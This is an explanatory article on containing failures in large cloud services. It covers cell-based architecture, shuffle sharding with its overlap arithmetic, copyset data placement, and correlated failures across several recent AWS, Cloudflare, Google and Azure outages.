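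The right cell size depends on the failures one expects. If each node has an independent 10% chance of being down, a three-node cell loses its majority 2.8% of the time and a seven-node cell only 0.27%. But smaller cells do better in a disaster that takes out 60% of all nodes at random, when about 35% of three-node cells keep a majority, compared with 29% of seven-node cells. Such disasters are rare, but Physalia has to work during them. Seven nodes also protect the data better, because every change is stored on at least four disks. The designers estimate that this makes the data about 5,000 times as durable as the two copies of the volume itself. Larger cells use more resources, but the data is so small that this hardly mattered.

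#### How cells share servers without failing together

Each node belongs to many cells, so Physalia's cells have separate data but share machines. AWS's guide describes a stricter separation. In Physalia, a poison request can crash the software on all seven of a cell's nodes, and every other cell that uses any of those nodes then loses them too.

To limit the damage, the control plane gives each node a different mix of cells where it can. Any other cell then usually shares only one or two nodes with the failed cell. That leaves it at least five of its seven nodes, enough for a majority, so only the cell that received the poison request stops working.

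#### Placement near the client

Most databases are designed to be reachable from everywhere, but a volume's data in Physalia is needed in only three places: the virtual machine that uses the volume, the server with the primary copy and the server with the replica. Physalia can therefore place a cell close to those three, with little network equipment in between that might fail.

In a simplified example from Brooker and colleagues, all three are in the same row of a data centre. Physalia puts the cell's seven nodes in that row too, because if the row fails, the virtual machine also fails and cannot use the volume. It spreads the nodes over at least three racks and three power supplies, with no majority on any one supply, so the cell keeps working if one rack or one supply fails. If the customer attaches the volume to a machine elsewhere, Physalia replaces the nodes one at a time with closer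 ones, usually within a minute.

Clients find their cell through a cache that lists its nodes. If the cache fails, they can keep using old entries. Nodes that a cell has left record where it moved. An outdated entry may delay a request but cannot produce a wrong answer.

#### Colours

The control plane also assigns each cell a colour and builds it only from nodes of that colour. Nodes of different colours never communicate, which makes an overload or a poison request much less likely to spread between colours. AWS installs updates one colour at a time and monitors each colour separately.

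This matters particularly for a database that tolerates failures, because a cell keeps working after losing up to three nodes. A bad update that spreads gradually over all nodes can therefore go unnoticed until half of them have it. By then, many cells are about to lose their majority. If AWS updates one colour completely, the fault shows up in that colour's cells while the others still run the old version.

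#### What the results support

By 2020, AWS was running Physalia in over 60 availability zones. Brooker and colleagues compared monthly availability at one of these installations before and after the switch to Physalia. They measured how often the server with a volume's primary copy reached the configuration store on the first try, and found a clear improvement (p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵). If Physalia had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about once in 13,000 comparisons. The p-value does not measure the size of the improvement. The team also counted the hours per month in which errors exceeded an internal goal of 0.05%.

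Most claims about cells have weaker evidence than this comparison, which comes from a real system under real load. But AWS replaced the whole configuration store, changing its software, placement and division of data at the same time, so the result does not show how much the cells contributed. The old system had both infrastructure failures and short overloads, and different parts of the new design address each. Physalia also introduced a new kind of failure when its control plane misidentified some damaged cells as empty and deleted them.

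To examine placement separately, the researchers simulated a data centre network in which some switches failed, and compared Physalia with a database at a single point. Even a crude method, which swapped nodes between cells at random whenever this brought them closer to their clients, lowered the probability of losing access, at best to a quarter of the single database's. The model was outdated and left out the redundant connections of real networks. The researchers expected similar results in kind with those connections, but very different failure statistics, so the fourfold gain is not a prediction for real data centres. The gain also depends on placing data near its users, which requires the operator to know who they are.

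### Slack and Roblox move running services into cells

Few companies have published accounts of converting a large, running service to cells. Slack, the workplace messaging service, has described its conversion, which followed an outage on June 30, 2021. A faulty network link disrupted traffic between one availability zone and several others for 48 minutes. The cloud provider removed the link and later put it back into service, but it failed again the same afternoon.

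Slack had servers in several availability zones and should have been able to do without one. But a single user action can set off hundreds of internal calls, and Slack's servers made these calls across zones, so a fault in one zone caused errors for users everywhere. In *We Should Be Able to Drain an AZ*, a Tern Stories interview, the engineer Cooper Bethea recalls an error rate of around 1%. The engineers could see which zone was at fault but hesitated to remove a third of the site's capacity, which they had never tried.

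By August 2023, after about a year and a half of work, Slack had made each zone a cell for its most critical services. These services now call only services in their own zone, so engineers can empty a zone by directing new user requests elsewhere. The engineers wanted to move as much traffic as possible within five minutes, cause no visible errors, and return traffic in steps as small as 1%. Web servers were easy to convert because they store nothing permanently. Databases were much harder because only one copy of each piece of data accepts changes at a time. To empty a zone, Slack had to switch that role to a copy in another zone, quickly and reliably, for thousands of groups of copies.

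By the time Bethea left, Slack could empty a zone of all its critical services and practised this every week. The five-minute goal is a target for how quickly engineers can react, and neither account reports how much downtime emptying zones prevented. Bethea found that configuration mistakes caused outages much more often than broken equipment did. Emptying a zone also helps with a configuration mistake if the mistake has reached only that zone.

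Slack's zones can take over from one another because they hold copies of the same data and any zone can serve any user, so they are not cells in AWS's sense. Corrupted data would reach all of them, and a sender moved to another zone could repeat a harmful request there.

In October 2021, a fault in one component of one Roblox data centre grew into a 73-hour outage of the whole platform. Roblox (2023) reported that, two years later, it had placed close to 30,000 of its nearly 145,000 machines in cells of about 1,400 machines each. With about a fifth of the machines, these cells handled more than 70% of back-end traffic at peak times. The company also reported saving 125 million hours of use per month in the first half of 2023, compared with a year earlier. It credited all its work on resilience, including a second data centre, so the figure does not measure the effect of cells alone. Roblox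 (2025) still described itself as in transition to cells.

Roblox also wants healthy cells to take over from failed ones, but it acknowledges that if a poison request has brought down a cell, redirecting that cell's traffic delivers the same request to the next. To prevent this, Roblox would have to recognise and block the harmful requests while letting the rest through, and in 2023 it was still looking for a way to do so. AWS's stricter cells avoid the problem by not moving customers out of a failed cell, so those customers have to wait until it recovers.

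## Shuffle sharding: giving each customer a different mix of servers

When a cell fails, all of its customers lose service. Shuffle sharding gives each customer a set of servers, called a shuffle shard. These sets partly overlap, but few customers have exactly the same one. An older AWS post compares this to dealing a hand of cards, putting the cards back, shuffling and dealing again. Two hands may have a card in common, but they will rarely be identical.

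### Eight workers and 28 pairs

In the earlier example, one customer's poison request crashed all eight of a service's workers. If the operator divides the workers into four fixed pairs, the request can crash only one pair, but that pair serves a quarter of the customers. With shuffle sharding, a customer can be assigned any two of the eight workers. There are eight choices for the first worker and seven for the second, and the order doesn't matter, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. This number is usually written C(8,2).

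Suppose the poison request comes from a customer on workers 1 and 4 and crashes both. For another customer with a random pair, there are three possible outcomes:

- It loses both workers if its pair is also 1 and 4. That is one pair out of 28.
- It loses one worker if it has one of the two crashed workers and one of the six healthy ones. That is 2 × 6 = 12 pairs out of 28.
- It loses neither if both of its workers are among the healthy six. That is C(6,2) = 15 pairs out of 28.

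About 3.6% of customers lose both workers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. With 280 customers spread evenly over the pairs, the faulty customer cuts off service for nine others.

There are 28 sets of two workers and 70 sets of four. The older AWS post gives 56 and 1,680 because workers 1 and 4 were counted as a different set from workers 4 and 1. The post's author, Colm MacCárthaigh, later corrected the same slip in the card example but left these two figures unchanged.

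Shuffle sharding spreads the same loss of capacity across more customers. Under either arrangement, two of the eight workers are down and the average customer has lost a quarter of its workers. With fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose both workers and the rest lose none. With shuffled pairs, most of the affected customers lose only one and can continue on the other.

### The general formula

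If a service has n servers and gives each tenant k of them, the chance that two random tenants share exactly j servers is

C(k,j) × C(n−k,k−j) / C(n,k)

The first factor counts the ways to pick the j shared servers from the first tenant's set. The second counts the ways to fill the rest of the second tenant's set with servers the first tenant doesn't have. The divisor is the number of possible sets.

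Cortex and Loki are open-source monitoring systems, and Loki stores logs. Cortex's manual and Grafana's *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding*, which covers Loki, both use the example of a service with 50 servers that assigns four to each tenant. There are about 230,000 possible sets of four, and two random tenants overlap as follows.

| Servers in common | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
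| One | 26% |
| Two | 2.7% |
| Three | 0.08% |
| All four | 0.0004% |

The sets have to be small compared with the whole pool. If each tenant had four workers from a pool of only eight, the chance that another tenant's set matched the four crashed workers exactly would be one in 70. The chance that it included none of them would also be only one in 70, and more than half of all possible sets would lose exactly two workers.

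### Retries and spare capacity

A customer who loses one of two workers keeps the service only if failed requests are retried on the other worker. Suppose a customer's software sends half its requests to worker 1 and half to worker 8. When worker 1 crashes, half of the requests fail unless the software retries them on worker 8. If no customer's software retried failed requests, a quarter of all requests would fail, the same proportion as with fixed pairs.

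AWS's older post therefore recommends that the client try each server in its set until one answers. The number of retries limits the useful size of a set. With three retries, which the post calls a common value, a client can try at most four servers.

The retries have to stay within the customer's own set of servers. A router that sent failed requests to any free server would again spread the poison request across the whole service. The remaining servers in the set also need spare capacity, or the retries will overload them.

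According to AWS, shuffle sharding usually comes at no additional cost because it only rearranges existing servers. It needs no extra servers, but each one may need more spare capacity. Suppose all 28 pairs have equally many customers with equal traffic. After a poison request crashes two workers, each of the other six has about 29% more work. With fixed pairs, they would have no extra work, because the crashed pair's customers would be offline.

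When a single worker breaks down by chance, shuffle sharding needs less spare capacity than fixed pairs do. The other seven workers share the broken worker's load, which adds about 14% to each. In a fixed pair, its partner would have to do twice its normal work. In practice the load is never this even, and according to Cortex's manual, shuffle sharding can leave servers less evenly loaded than spreading every tenant over all of them.

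### Dealing the sets by hash or by search

An operator can compute each customer's set of servers from a hash. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that runs containers on many machines, assigns its users to queues this way. According to its design document, *KEP-1040* (2019), the system hashes the user's name into a large number, then repeatedly divides that number to choose the user's set of queues, called a "hand".

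For example, suppose there are eight queues, numbered 0 to 7, a hand is two queues, and the hash is 43. Dividing 43 by 8 gives 5 with a remainder of 3, so the first queue is number 3. Seven queues remain: 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Dividing the quotient, 5, by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, and position 5 in the list of remaining queues, counting from zero, is number 6. The hand is queues 3 and 6. The method can't deal queue 3 twice because it is removed from the list before the second draw.

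Any program that knows the customer's name and the number of servers computes the same assignment, so nobody has to store or distribute a table of assignments. pkg.go.dev's *shuffleshard* (2025) documents a function that does this, published by Replicate, which runs AI models for customers. The latest version of the software no longer includes the function.

With simple hashing, changing the number of servers changes the divisions and therefore most of the sets, as with the modulo rule for cells. Cortex avoids this by placing its servers on a hash ring, so adding or removing one server replaces at most one member of each tenant's set. Simple hashing also can't rule out an unlucky overlap between sets.

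A search can limit how many servers any two customers share. AWS published a library called Infima that can assign servers with or without this search. When searching, it draws a random set of servers, compares it with every set already assigned, and draws again if the overlap is too large, so it has to keep a record of all assignments. In one of AWS's examples, each customer gets four of 20 servers, and no two customers share more than two.

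The overlap rule also limits how many customers the service can have. There are 4,845 ways to choose four servers from 20, but no two customers can share three servers, so each group of three can belong to only one customer. There are 1,140 groups of three, and each customer's set of four servers contains four of them, so the service can have at most 1,140 / 4 = 285 customers. A random search may get stuck before it reaches that number. To add more customers after that, the operator has to add servers or accept more overlap.

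Both of Infima's methods can also spread each customer's set of workers over several availability zones. If eight workers are divided equally between two zones and every customer gets two from each, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible sets of four instead of 70, but every customer keeps two workers when one zone fails.

### Route 53

AWS invented shuffle sharding for Route 53, its service for hosting DNS records. Attackers often try to knock out such services with a distributed denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests from many machines at once. Adding servers is a poor defence because, according to AWS, each one costs the provider thousands of dollars, while the attacker can add fake clients for pennies. Buying enough traffic-filtering equipment to cover every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the launch by months. The engineers wanted to spend money only on the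 domains under attack.

AWS created 2,048 virtual name servers and assigned four to each domain. The virtual servers are not tied to particular machines, so AWS can move them around. There are C(2048,4), or about 730 billion, possible sets of four, and two random domains have no server in common more than 99% of the time. An attack on a domain raises traffic on its four virtual servers, so AWS can identify the target and move it to capacity reserved for attacks. The target then need not stay offline either.

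AWS writes that such an attack has no noticeable effect on other customers' domains, but publishes no measurements to support this. The overlap figures count only virtual servers, so two domains with none in common could still share a physical machine. The protection therefore depends partly on how AWS places the virtual servers.

Even with 730 billion sets, random assignment would give some domains mostly the same servers. A million domains form about 500 billion pairs, and on average roughly 5,600 of those pairs would have three servers in common. There would also be about an even chance that at least two domains had identical sets. AWS therefore checks each new assignment and never lets two domains share more than two servers.

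This rule lowers the upper limit on the number of domains Route 53 can hold from 730 billion to about 357 million. The new limit is C(2048,3) / C(4,3), using the same counting method as before. It is calculated from AWS's numbers, but AWS does not publish it.

The true limit is probably even lower. AWS divides its name servers into four groups, or "stripes", and gives every domain one server from each, according to a post that the technology site Bizety quotes. Each stripe uses a different domain ending. In an example from AWS, one customer has server 487 under .com, 867 under .net, 1410 under .org and 1701 under .co.uk. If each stripe has 512 servers, which fits these numbers, there are 512⁴, or about 69 billion, possible sets of four servers. But under the overlap rule, no two domains can have the same servers in the first three stripes, so there can be at most 512³, or about 134 million,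 domains.

The stripes protect against a different fault, the loss of a location. AWS answers DNS requests from more than 50 locations around the world, and each handles only some of the stripes. If one loses power or its internet connection, a program looking up a domain can use that domain's servers in another stripe, which other locations handle.

Customers have already run into one such limit. Route 53 no longer accepts new entries for example.com, a name commonly used for tests. A contributor named Scott explains on AWS's question-and-answer site that Route 53 has used up the unique combinations of servers for that name. People probably haven't created 134 million entries called example.com, so a stricter rule presumably applies to entries with the same name, since a server holding two of them would have no basis for choosing which to answer from. If entries with the same name can't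 share any server, there is room for only 512 of them.

AWS has since built shuffle sharding into many other services. It also applies the method at several levels to separate a customer's own customers from one another.

### Shuffle sharding for queues

A service can also give each tenant a set of queues instead of a set of servers. Clients then don't need to retry, because the service can check which queue is shortest. *Handling billions of invocations*, by Aleksandrov and Pandey, describes how AWS Lambda does this for jobs whose callers don't wait for an answer. Lambda assigns each tenant several randomly chosen queues and puts each new job in the one with the smallest backlog. If another tenant fills one of those queues, new jobs go to a different one.

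Lambda previously used consistent hashing to give each tenant a single queue, so a tenant sharing a queue with a very busy tenant had no other queue to use. With 100 queues, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. The figure of 100 is illustrative, as Aleksandrov and Pandey do not give Lambda's real number. They call shuffle sharding "remarkably effective" but report no before-and-after figures. Lambda also watches for tenants with sudden bursts of legitimate work, such as holiday shopping traffic, and moves them to queues of their own.

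Giving each user a separate queue would be fairest but requires as many queues as users. Brooker (2026), in *SFQ*, describes an alternative from a 1990 paper by Paul McKenney on network traffic. It hashes users to a fixed number of queues and changes the hash function from time to time, so that nobody stays behind a heavy user for long. Brooker suggests combining this with shuffle sharding by giving each customer a few queues, sending every request to the shortest of them, and changing the sets periodically.

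Changing the sets helps against overload but is dangerous with poison requests. A customer whose requests crash servers would get a fresh set at every change and could eventually reach every server. Cortex has a similar problem even without planned changes. When one of its query servers crashes, Cortex immediately replaces it in the tenant's set with a healthy one. If the tenant keeps repeating the query that caused the crash, each replacement crashes too, and the crashes spread through the pool. According to the Cortex manual, this practically defeats the purpose of shuffle sharding.

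Cortex and Loki therefore let the operator delay the replacement, and both manuals suggest one minute. During that time the tenant has fewer servers, even if it didn't cause the crash. Automatic replacement is normally a good way to recover from a failed machine, so an operator who adds shuffle sharding to an existing service may easily overlook how the two interact.

### When many tenants misbehave at once

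The figures so far assume a single faulty tenant. With eight workers, a second faulty tenant on a separate pair brings the number of crashed workers to four. A customer is cut off if both of its workers are among those four, which is true of C(4,2) = 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21%. A third faulty tenant on another separate pair raises this to C(6,2) = 15 pairs, or 54%, and a fourth takes down the whole service.

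Fixed pairs would do worse than shuffle sharding, with two faulty tenants cutting off 50% of customers and three cutting off 75%. But shuffle sharding loses its advantage quickly, because the second faulty tenant multiplies the share of customers cut off by six.

A larger pool delays the decline but does not prevent it. In a service with 50 servers and random sets of four, one faulty tenant cuts off an average of 0.0004% of the others. Five faulty tenants cut off about 1%, ten about 10%, and twenty about 43%. (These are calculations from the same counting method and assume that every faulty tenant crashes its entire set.)

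Kubernetes publishes similar figures for overload. Every Kubernetes cluster has an API server, which receives all requests to create, change or inspect what runs there. A buggy program that floods it with requests could stop everyone else's work. To prevent this, the server assigns each user a set of queues, called a hand. It puts each request in whichever of the user's queues has the least work, and gives all the queues equal turns. The table, from Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, shows the chance that heavy users occupy every queue in a light user's hand.

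| Queues per user | Total queues | One heavy user | Four heavy users | Sixteen heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32 | 1 in 226 million | 11% | 99% |
| 8 | 64 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 0.05% | 36% |
| 8 | 128 | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 256 | 1 in 369 billion | 0.00003% | 0.09% |

With 64 queues, a hand of eight protects light users almost perfectly against one heavy user, but fails for about a third of them when there are sixteen heavy users. Dealing ten queues instead of eight lowers the risk from one heavy user to 1 in 151 billion, but raises the risk from sixteen to 50%, because each heavy user then fills more queues. Adding queues lowers both risks but uses more memory. An operator who considers only the chance of two users having the same hand will therefore choose hands that are too large for times when there are many heavy users.

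These queues isolate users less than separate servers would, because they all feed the same API server. A request that crashed that server would stop service for everyone using it, whichever queue the request came from. A light user whose queues are all occupied by heavy users' requests has to wait behind them, or gets an error if the queues are full, but is not permanently cut off.

Many tenants can realistically become faulty at once when they run AI agents, because agents of different tenants may use the same model or prompt and may then misbehave together. Suppose a platform has 100 tenants and 50 tool servers, and assigns each tenant four of them. Twenty of the tenants use a new model version that starts to write tool requests in a form that crashes the servers. By the calculation above, about 43% of the other tenants would lose all four of their servers.

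The choice of partition key can create the same problem with only one faulty tenant. Kubernetes' design document warns that if an administrator separates requests by user name but the bad behaviour follows some other boundary, it will spread over all the queues. An agent platform makes this mistake if it gives each agent its own set of servers. If one customer then runs 50 agents with the same faulty prompt, they crash nearly all of the 50 servers, and about 94% of other users lose their whole set. If the platform uses the customer number as the key instead, the 50 agents share one set and can crash only four servers.

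No choice of key contains every agent fault, because a fault can come from the customer, the prompt, the model or the tool. The platform could assign sets of servers by model version instead, but then one customer's harmful request, sent to several models, would reach several sets. It could also divide the servers into large groups by model version and assign each customer a set within the appropriate group. A bad version would then crash only its own group, but each group would have fewer servers and therefore fewer possible sets.

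### Why stored data is harder

So far, any server in a tenant's set could handle any of that tenant's requests. If the servers also store the tenant's data, every change to the set means moving or finding data. In Cortex, for example, some servers hold recent measurements in memory. If the operator reduces a tenant's set from six of these servers to four, queries no longer search the other two, which may still hold some of the tenant's data, so the answers may be incomplete. To avoid this, the operator has to make queries search all servers for a few hours before limiting them to the smaller set.

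AWS says shuffle sharding is "a bit trickier for stateful components", meaning those that store data. It recommends shuffle sharding within a cell but rules it out across cells, which by definition share nothing. If a customer's servers were in two cells, one poison request could harm both.

Having many different sets also makes it more likely that losing several workers at once will destroy some customers' stored data. Suppose that each customer's data is stored only on the two workers of its pair, and that a power failure destroys two of the eight workers at random. With four fixed pairs, the two destroyed workers are partners in 4 of the 28 possible cases, and then a quarter of the customers lose their data. In the other 24 cases, nobody does. If customers are spread evenly over all 28 pairs, every such failure destroys the data of one customer in 28. The expected loss is the same in both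 arrangements, but with fixed pairs the losses are rarer and larger.

Here, unlike with a poison request, the workers fail at random. A poison request always crashes every worker in one customer's set, so the harm is limited if few other customers have exactly the same set. With random failures, having more different sets makes it more likely that at least one has failed completely.

*Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) examined this effect in large storage systems. These systems divide data into chunks and usually store three copies of each on random machines. This protects well against the failure of a single machine. But when a whole cluster loses power, typically 0.5 to 1% of its machines fail to restart. In a cluster of 5,000, that can be 50 machines. The chance that all three copies of a particular chunk were on those 50 is about one in a million, but the cluster stores tens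 of millions of chunks, so it will almost certainly lose some.

A copyset is a group of machines that holds all copies of some chunk. Using fewer copysets makes data loss less likely when several machines fail together. In a small example with nine machines, each chunk's second and third copies go to two machines chosen at random from the four after the first. This creates 54 copysets out of 84 possible groups of three machines, so if three machines fail together, the chance of losing data is 54/84, or 64%. An arrangement with only six copysets lowers the chance to 7% and still spreads each machine's data over four others.

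For larger clusters, their method puts all machines in random order, cuts the list into groups of three, and repeats this as often as necessary to spread the data widely enough. Each chunk may be stored only on one of the resulting groups. They calculated the chance of losing data when 1% of 5,000 machines fail at once:

- For RAMCloud, a storage system that keeps its main copies in memory, it falls from 99.99% to 0.15%.
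- For Facebook's version of the storage system HDFS, it falls from 22.8% to 0.78%. Facebook already limited where copies could go, and the new method reduces the number of copysets further, from about 275,000 to 8,300.

These percentages were calculated from published details of the systems, not observed in real power failures. They measure how often data is lost, not how much. If the power failed once a year, the RAMCloud cluster would lose data about once every 625 years, but each loss would be about 64 gigabytes, the contents of an entire server.

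Many operators would accept that exchange. An engineering lead at Facebook told the researchers that losing even one block creates a large fixed amount of work, because staff have to find out what is missing and recover it. Luiz André Barroso of Google thought the choice depended on the system. Rare, large losses are better for services that cannot work well with even a small part of their data missing. Other services are better off with frequent small losses, which put less strain on the storage machines during repair.

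Fewer copysets can also make everyday repairs slower. If a machine shares its data with only two others, only those two can supply the copies when it breaks. Cidon and colleagues tested this on a real HDFS cluster of 39 machines. Rebuilding a lost machine's data took 642 seconds when data was spread over about four other machines, and 128 seconds when it was spread over about 24. At the same spread, their method was between 6% and 27% slower than random placement, which they attribute to the small size of the cluster. *Tiered Replication* (Cidon, Escriva and colleagues, 2015), a later design by some of the same researchers, aims to protect against simultaneous failures at much lower cost than copying a whole cluster to another location.

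An operator who shuffle-shards stored data therefore has to decide which fault to plan for. Using many different groups of machines limits the damage from one tenant's poison requests but makes it more likely that a power failure destroys data. A limited number of groups with little overlap is a compromise. The arrangement of nine machines in six groups, for example, never puts the same two machines together twice. A poison request that crashes one group leaves every other group with at least two of its three machines, and a random failure of three machines destroys data only 7% of the time.

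## What still links the cells: routers, control planes and simultaneous changes

A service split into ten cells still has a router, a control plane, software and often configuration that all the cells share. A fault in any of these can take down all ten at once. Independent failures almost never coincide in every cell, so shared faults, even if rare, largely determine how often everyone loses service.

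Suppose each cell is down 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year. If the cells fail independently, the probability that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.001^10, or 10⁻³⁰. Now suppose that 1% of each cell's downtime comes from common-cause faults that take down every cell. The probability of total failure becomes

0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)^10 ≈ 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, or about five minutes a year. The second term, for the independent faults, is only about 10⁻³⁰. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of faults that the cells share.

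Adding cells hardly changes the probability that all of them are down at once. It is about 1.1 in 100,000 with two cells and still 1 in 100,000 with a hundred, but halving the shared fraction halves it. The 1% shared fraction is only an illustration, and the model is crude because many real faults affect several cells but not all.

Brooker and colleagues write that "redundancy does not add availability if failures are highly correlated". Hardware failures are only weakly correlated. The paper cites a study in which one disk failure made a second within a week up to nine times as likely, but two disks rarely failed at the same time. In the team's experience, the main causes of downtime are things operators do, such as installing software, changing configuration and adding capacity. An operator can easily make any of these changes to every cell at once.

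### The router

Every request passes through the router, so its downtime adds to the cells' downtime. If the router in the example is down 0.01% of the time, the probability of total failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000.

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's shared entry point for internet traffic. It runs at more than 200 sites and forwards requests to the applications of hundreds of thousands of customers and to many of Microsoft's own services. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration crashed it worldwide. According to InfoQ (2025), the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. Even applications that were running normally behind Front Door could be unreachable. Dividing the service into sites and regions protects against broken hardware, but it did not contain this fault because all the sites had received the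 same configuration.

Besides choosing a destination, Front Door applies each customer's routing and firewall rules, so its servers hold a lot of data. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that a defect in the recovery process discarded the stored configurations after the crash. The servers then took about four and a half hours to rebuild them for every customer, including those with no traffic at the time. Microsoft's remedy is to load a site's busiest customers first and the others when a request for them arrives. It expected this to shorten the worst-case recovery to under ten minutes.

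A thin cell router avoids most of this work because it only needs to know which cell serves each customer. But even a simple router fails if its data is wrong. The DNS record behind the AWS outage of October 2025 was just a list of addresses, and the control plane had emptied it.

### The control plane

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains how this happened despite three copies of the program that updates the record. Each copy ran in a different availability zone so that losing one zone would not stop the updates. One copy was delayed and overwrote the newer plan with an older one, which another copy's cleanup then deleted. The delayed copy had checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, but only once, before the delays began.

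The deletion also left the system in a state that blocked updates from all three copies, and engineers had to repair it by hand. Running the copies in separate zones protected the program against a local failure, but all three controlled the same record, and the fault arose from how two working copies interacted.

A control plane can also damage the cells directly. This happened early in the use of Physalia, the AWS database with a separate cell for each storage volume. Its cells never coordinate with one another, but its control plane had power over all of them. A bug in the deployment tools returned a few nodes to an old version of the software. That version did not support a condition attached to some changes and applied them without it, so the data on those nodes began to differ from that on the other nodes of their cells. The corruption made the affected cells look empty to the control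 plane, which deleted them because its job included deleting empty cells.

AWS fixed the problem quickly, with little effect on customers, and added two safeguards. A rate limit stops the control plane from making changes faster than expected, and a "big red button" lets operators pause it safely. For example, if a control plane normally deletes ten cells an hour, a limit of 20 would stop it from deleting thousands before anyone intervened. But the limit applies equally to correct and wrong deletions, and it may slow legitimate work in an emergency. Brooker and colleagues also concluded that a node should refuse any change it can only partly interpret.

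The tools operators need to repair a system may depend on that system. During Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025, most customers could not log in to its control panel because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its engineers from the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 employees.

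### Configuration that goes everywhere at once

The Cloudflare outage began with a change to database permissions that engineers were making to one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, a database query produced the file that the bot-detection system reads, and the file came out too large only if the query ran on an updated part. Although the engineers changed the database gradually, each new file, good or bad, spread quickly to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025). The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack.

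Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, reports that the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The company's first report gives a longer timeline, with errors starting at 11:28 and most traffic flowing again at 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare again failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network, for about 25 minutes. Its engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a framework for building websites. While enlarging a memory buffer through the gradual release system, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed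 for years (Cloudflare, 2025).

Some divisions limited the spread of the error in December. It affected only customers who were on the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and used a particular set of security rules. The company's network in China was unaffected. After the November outage, Cloudflare had begun to fix its system for instant changes, but it had not finished by December.

Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, followed the same pattern. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report. Service Control, which checks permissions and quotas for requests to Google's services, runs as a separate copy with its own database in each region. Google had installed new code region by region from May 29, without trouble, because nothing yet required the faulty part to run. Two weeks later, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The databases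 copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed wherever it read the blank fields.

The division into regions did not contain the crash. One regional database could fail without the others, but Google had built them all to receive the same policies almost instantly. In its report, Google promises to spread such data in steps from then on, even where the business wants every region to have it at once.

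### Identical software

Google's regional copies of Service Control crashed together because they all ran the same code on the same data. Brooker and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in databases whose nodes process the same updates in the same order. The nodes end up in the same state, so they tend to hit the same bug at the same time, and their disks fill at the same rate.

During both outages, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one written in a different programming language. In November, the new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors. In December, only the old version failed. Having two versions spared some customers each time, but two incidents can't show how often this helps.

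Running different versions has its own danger. Physalia's cells became corrupted because a few nodes interpreted changes differently from the rest. Nodes that must agree with one another should therefore behave identically. Separate cells don't have to agree, so it is safer for one cell to run a different version from another. Maintaining two versions also means more testing and repair work. (Agents in separate cells that all use the same AI model have a similar common cause.)

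Duplicated equipment can fail in the same way. On October 20, 2026, a cable fault cut power to one of the three availability zones in Google's London region, europe-west2. The building normally had two power feeds, but engineers had disconnected the second for repairs. The batteries lasted only a few minutes, and Google Cloud (2026) reports that the emergency generators never started. The generators had two controllers for redundancy, but both ran the same logic and read the same sensors. Those sensors measured voltage on the far side of the disconnected switch, so both controllers registered a healthy power supply.

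### Load that moves to healthy cells

When one zone of a Google region lost power, automatic failover sent its work to the other two zones within minutes. Virtual machines, databases and queries competed for the remaining capacity, causing long queues and errors in zones that still had power, although customers could have expected to lose only the zone without it. Some control planes also kept sending requests to components in the dead zone and had to wait for those requests to time out. The main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes, although the data halls had power again after about an hour and 20 minutes.

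Google found no effects outside the europe-west2 region. Within it, some services withstood the loss of the zone as planned. Bigtable, a database service, switched customers who had paid for copies in several zones to a healthy copy. Apigee X, which manages companies' programming interfaces, was also supposed to survive the loss of a zone, by keeping one copy of its data in each. But a configuration error had put two of the three copies in the zone that lost power. The remaining copy had no majority, so Apigee X returned elevated errors for more than seven hours.

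Failover needs spare capacity. If n equal zones share the load evenly and one fails, each of the others takes on n/(n−1) times its normal load. Three zones can absorb the loss of one only if each normally uses no more than two-thirds of its capacity. At 60% use, the remaining two rise to 90%. At 70%, they would need 105%, so losing one zone overloads the other two. Ten cells could each run at up to 90%, provided that the work can move between cells and spreads evenly.

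Failover can also fail at the network level. On August 20, 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables unexpectedly reduced capacity between Google's data centres in Oregon. Google Cloud (2026) reports that automatic rerouting did not spread the traffic properly over the remaining cables. The resulting congestion and retries disrupted services throughout the region for two hours and 22 minutes. Other regions were again unaffected.

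The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how much damage the backlog can do after the original fault is gone. Engineers restored the DNS record after two hours and 37 minutes, but the outage as a whole lasted about 14 and a half hours. The rest of it spread through three systems:

- A system that manages the physical servers had lost its regular contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. It tried to restore contact with all of them, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish, and each expired attempt created more work. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the system.
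- Customers could then start new virtual machines, but the system that connects them to the network had its own backlog. Many new machines ran without a working connection.
- The health checks of AWS's load balancers tested machines whose connections were not ready and marked them as broken. Automatic failover removed working capacity from service until engineers switched it off.

The failure mostly stayed within AWS's northern Virginia region. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, called northern Virginia whenever certain users ran a query, so those users could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half.

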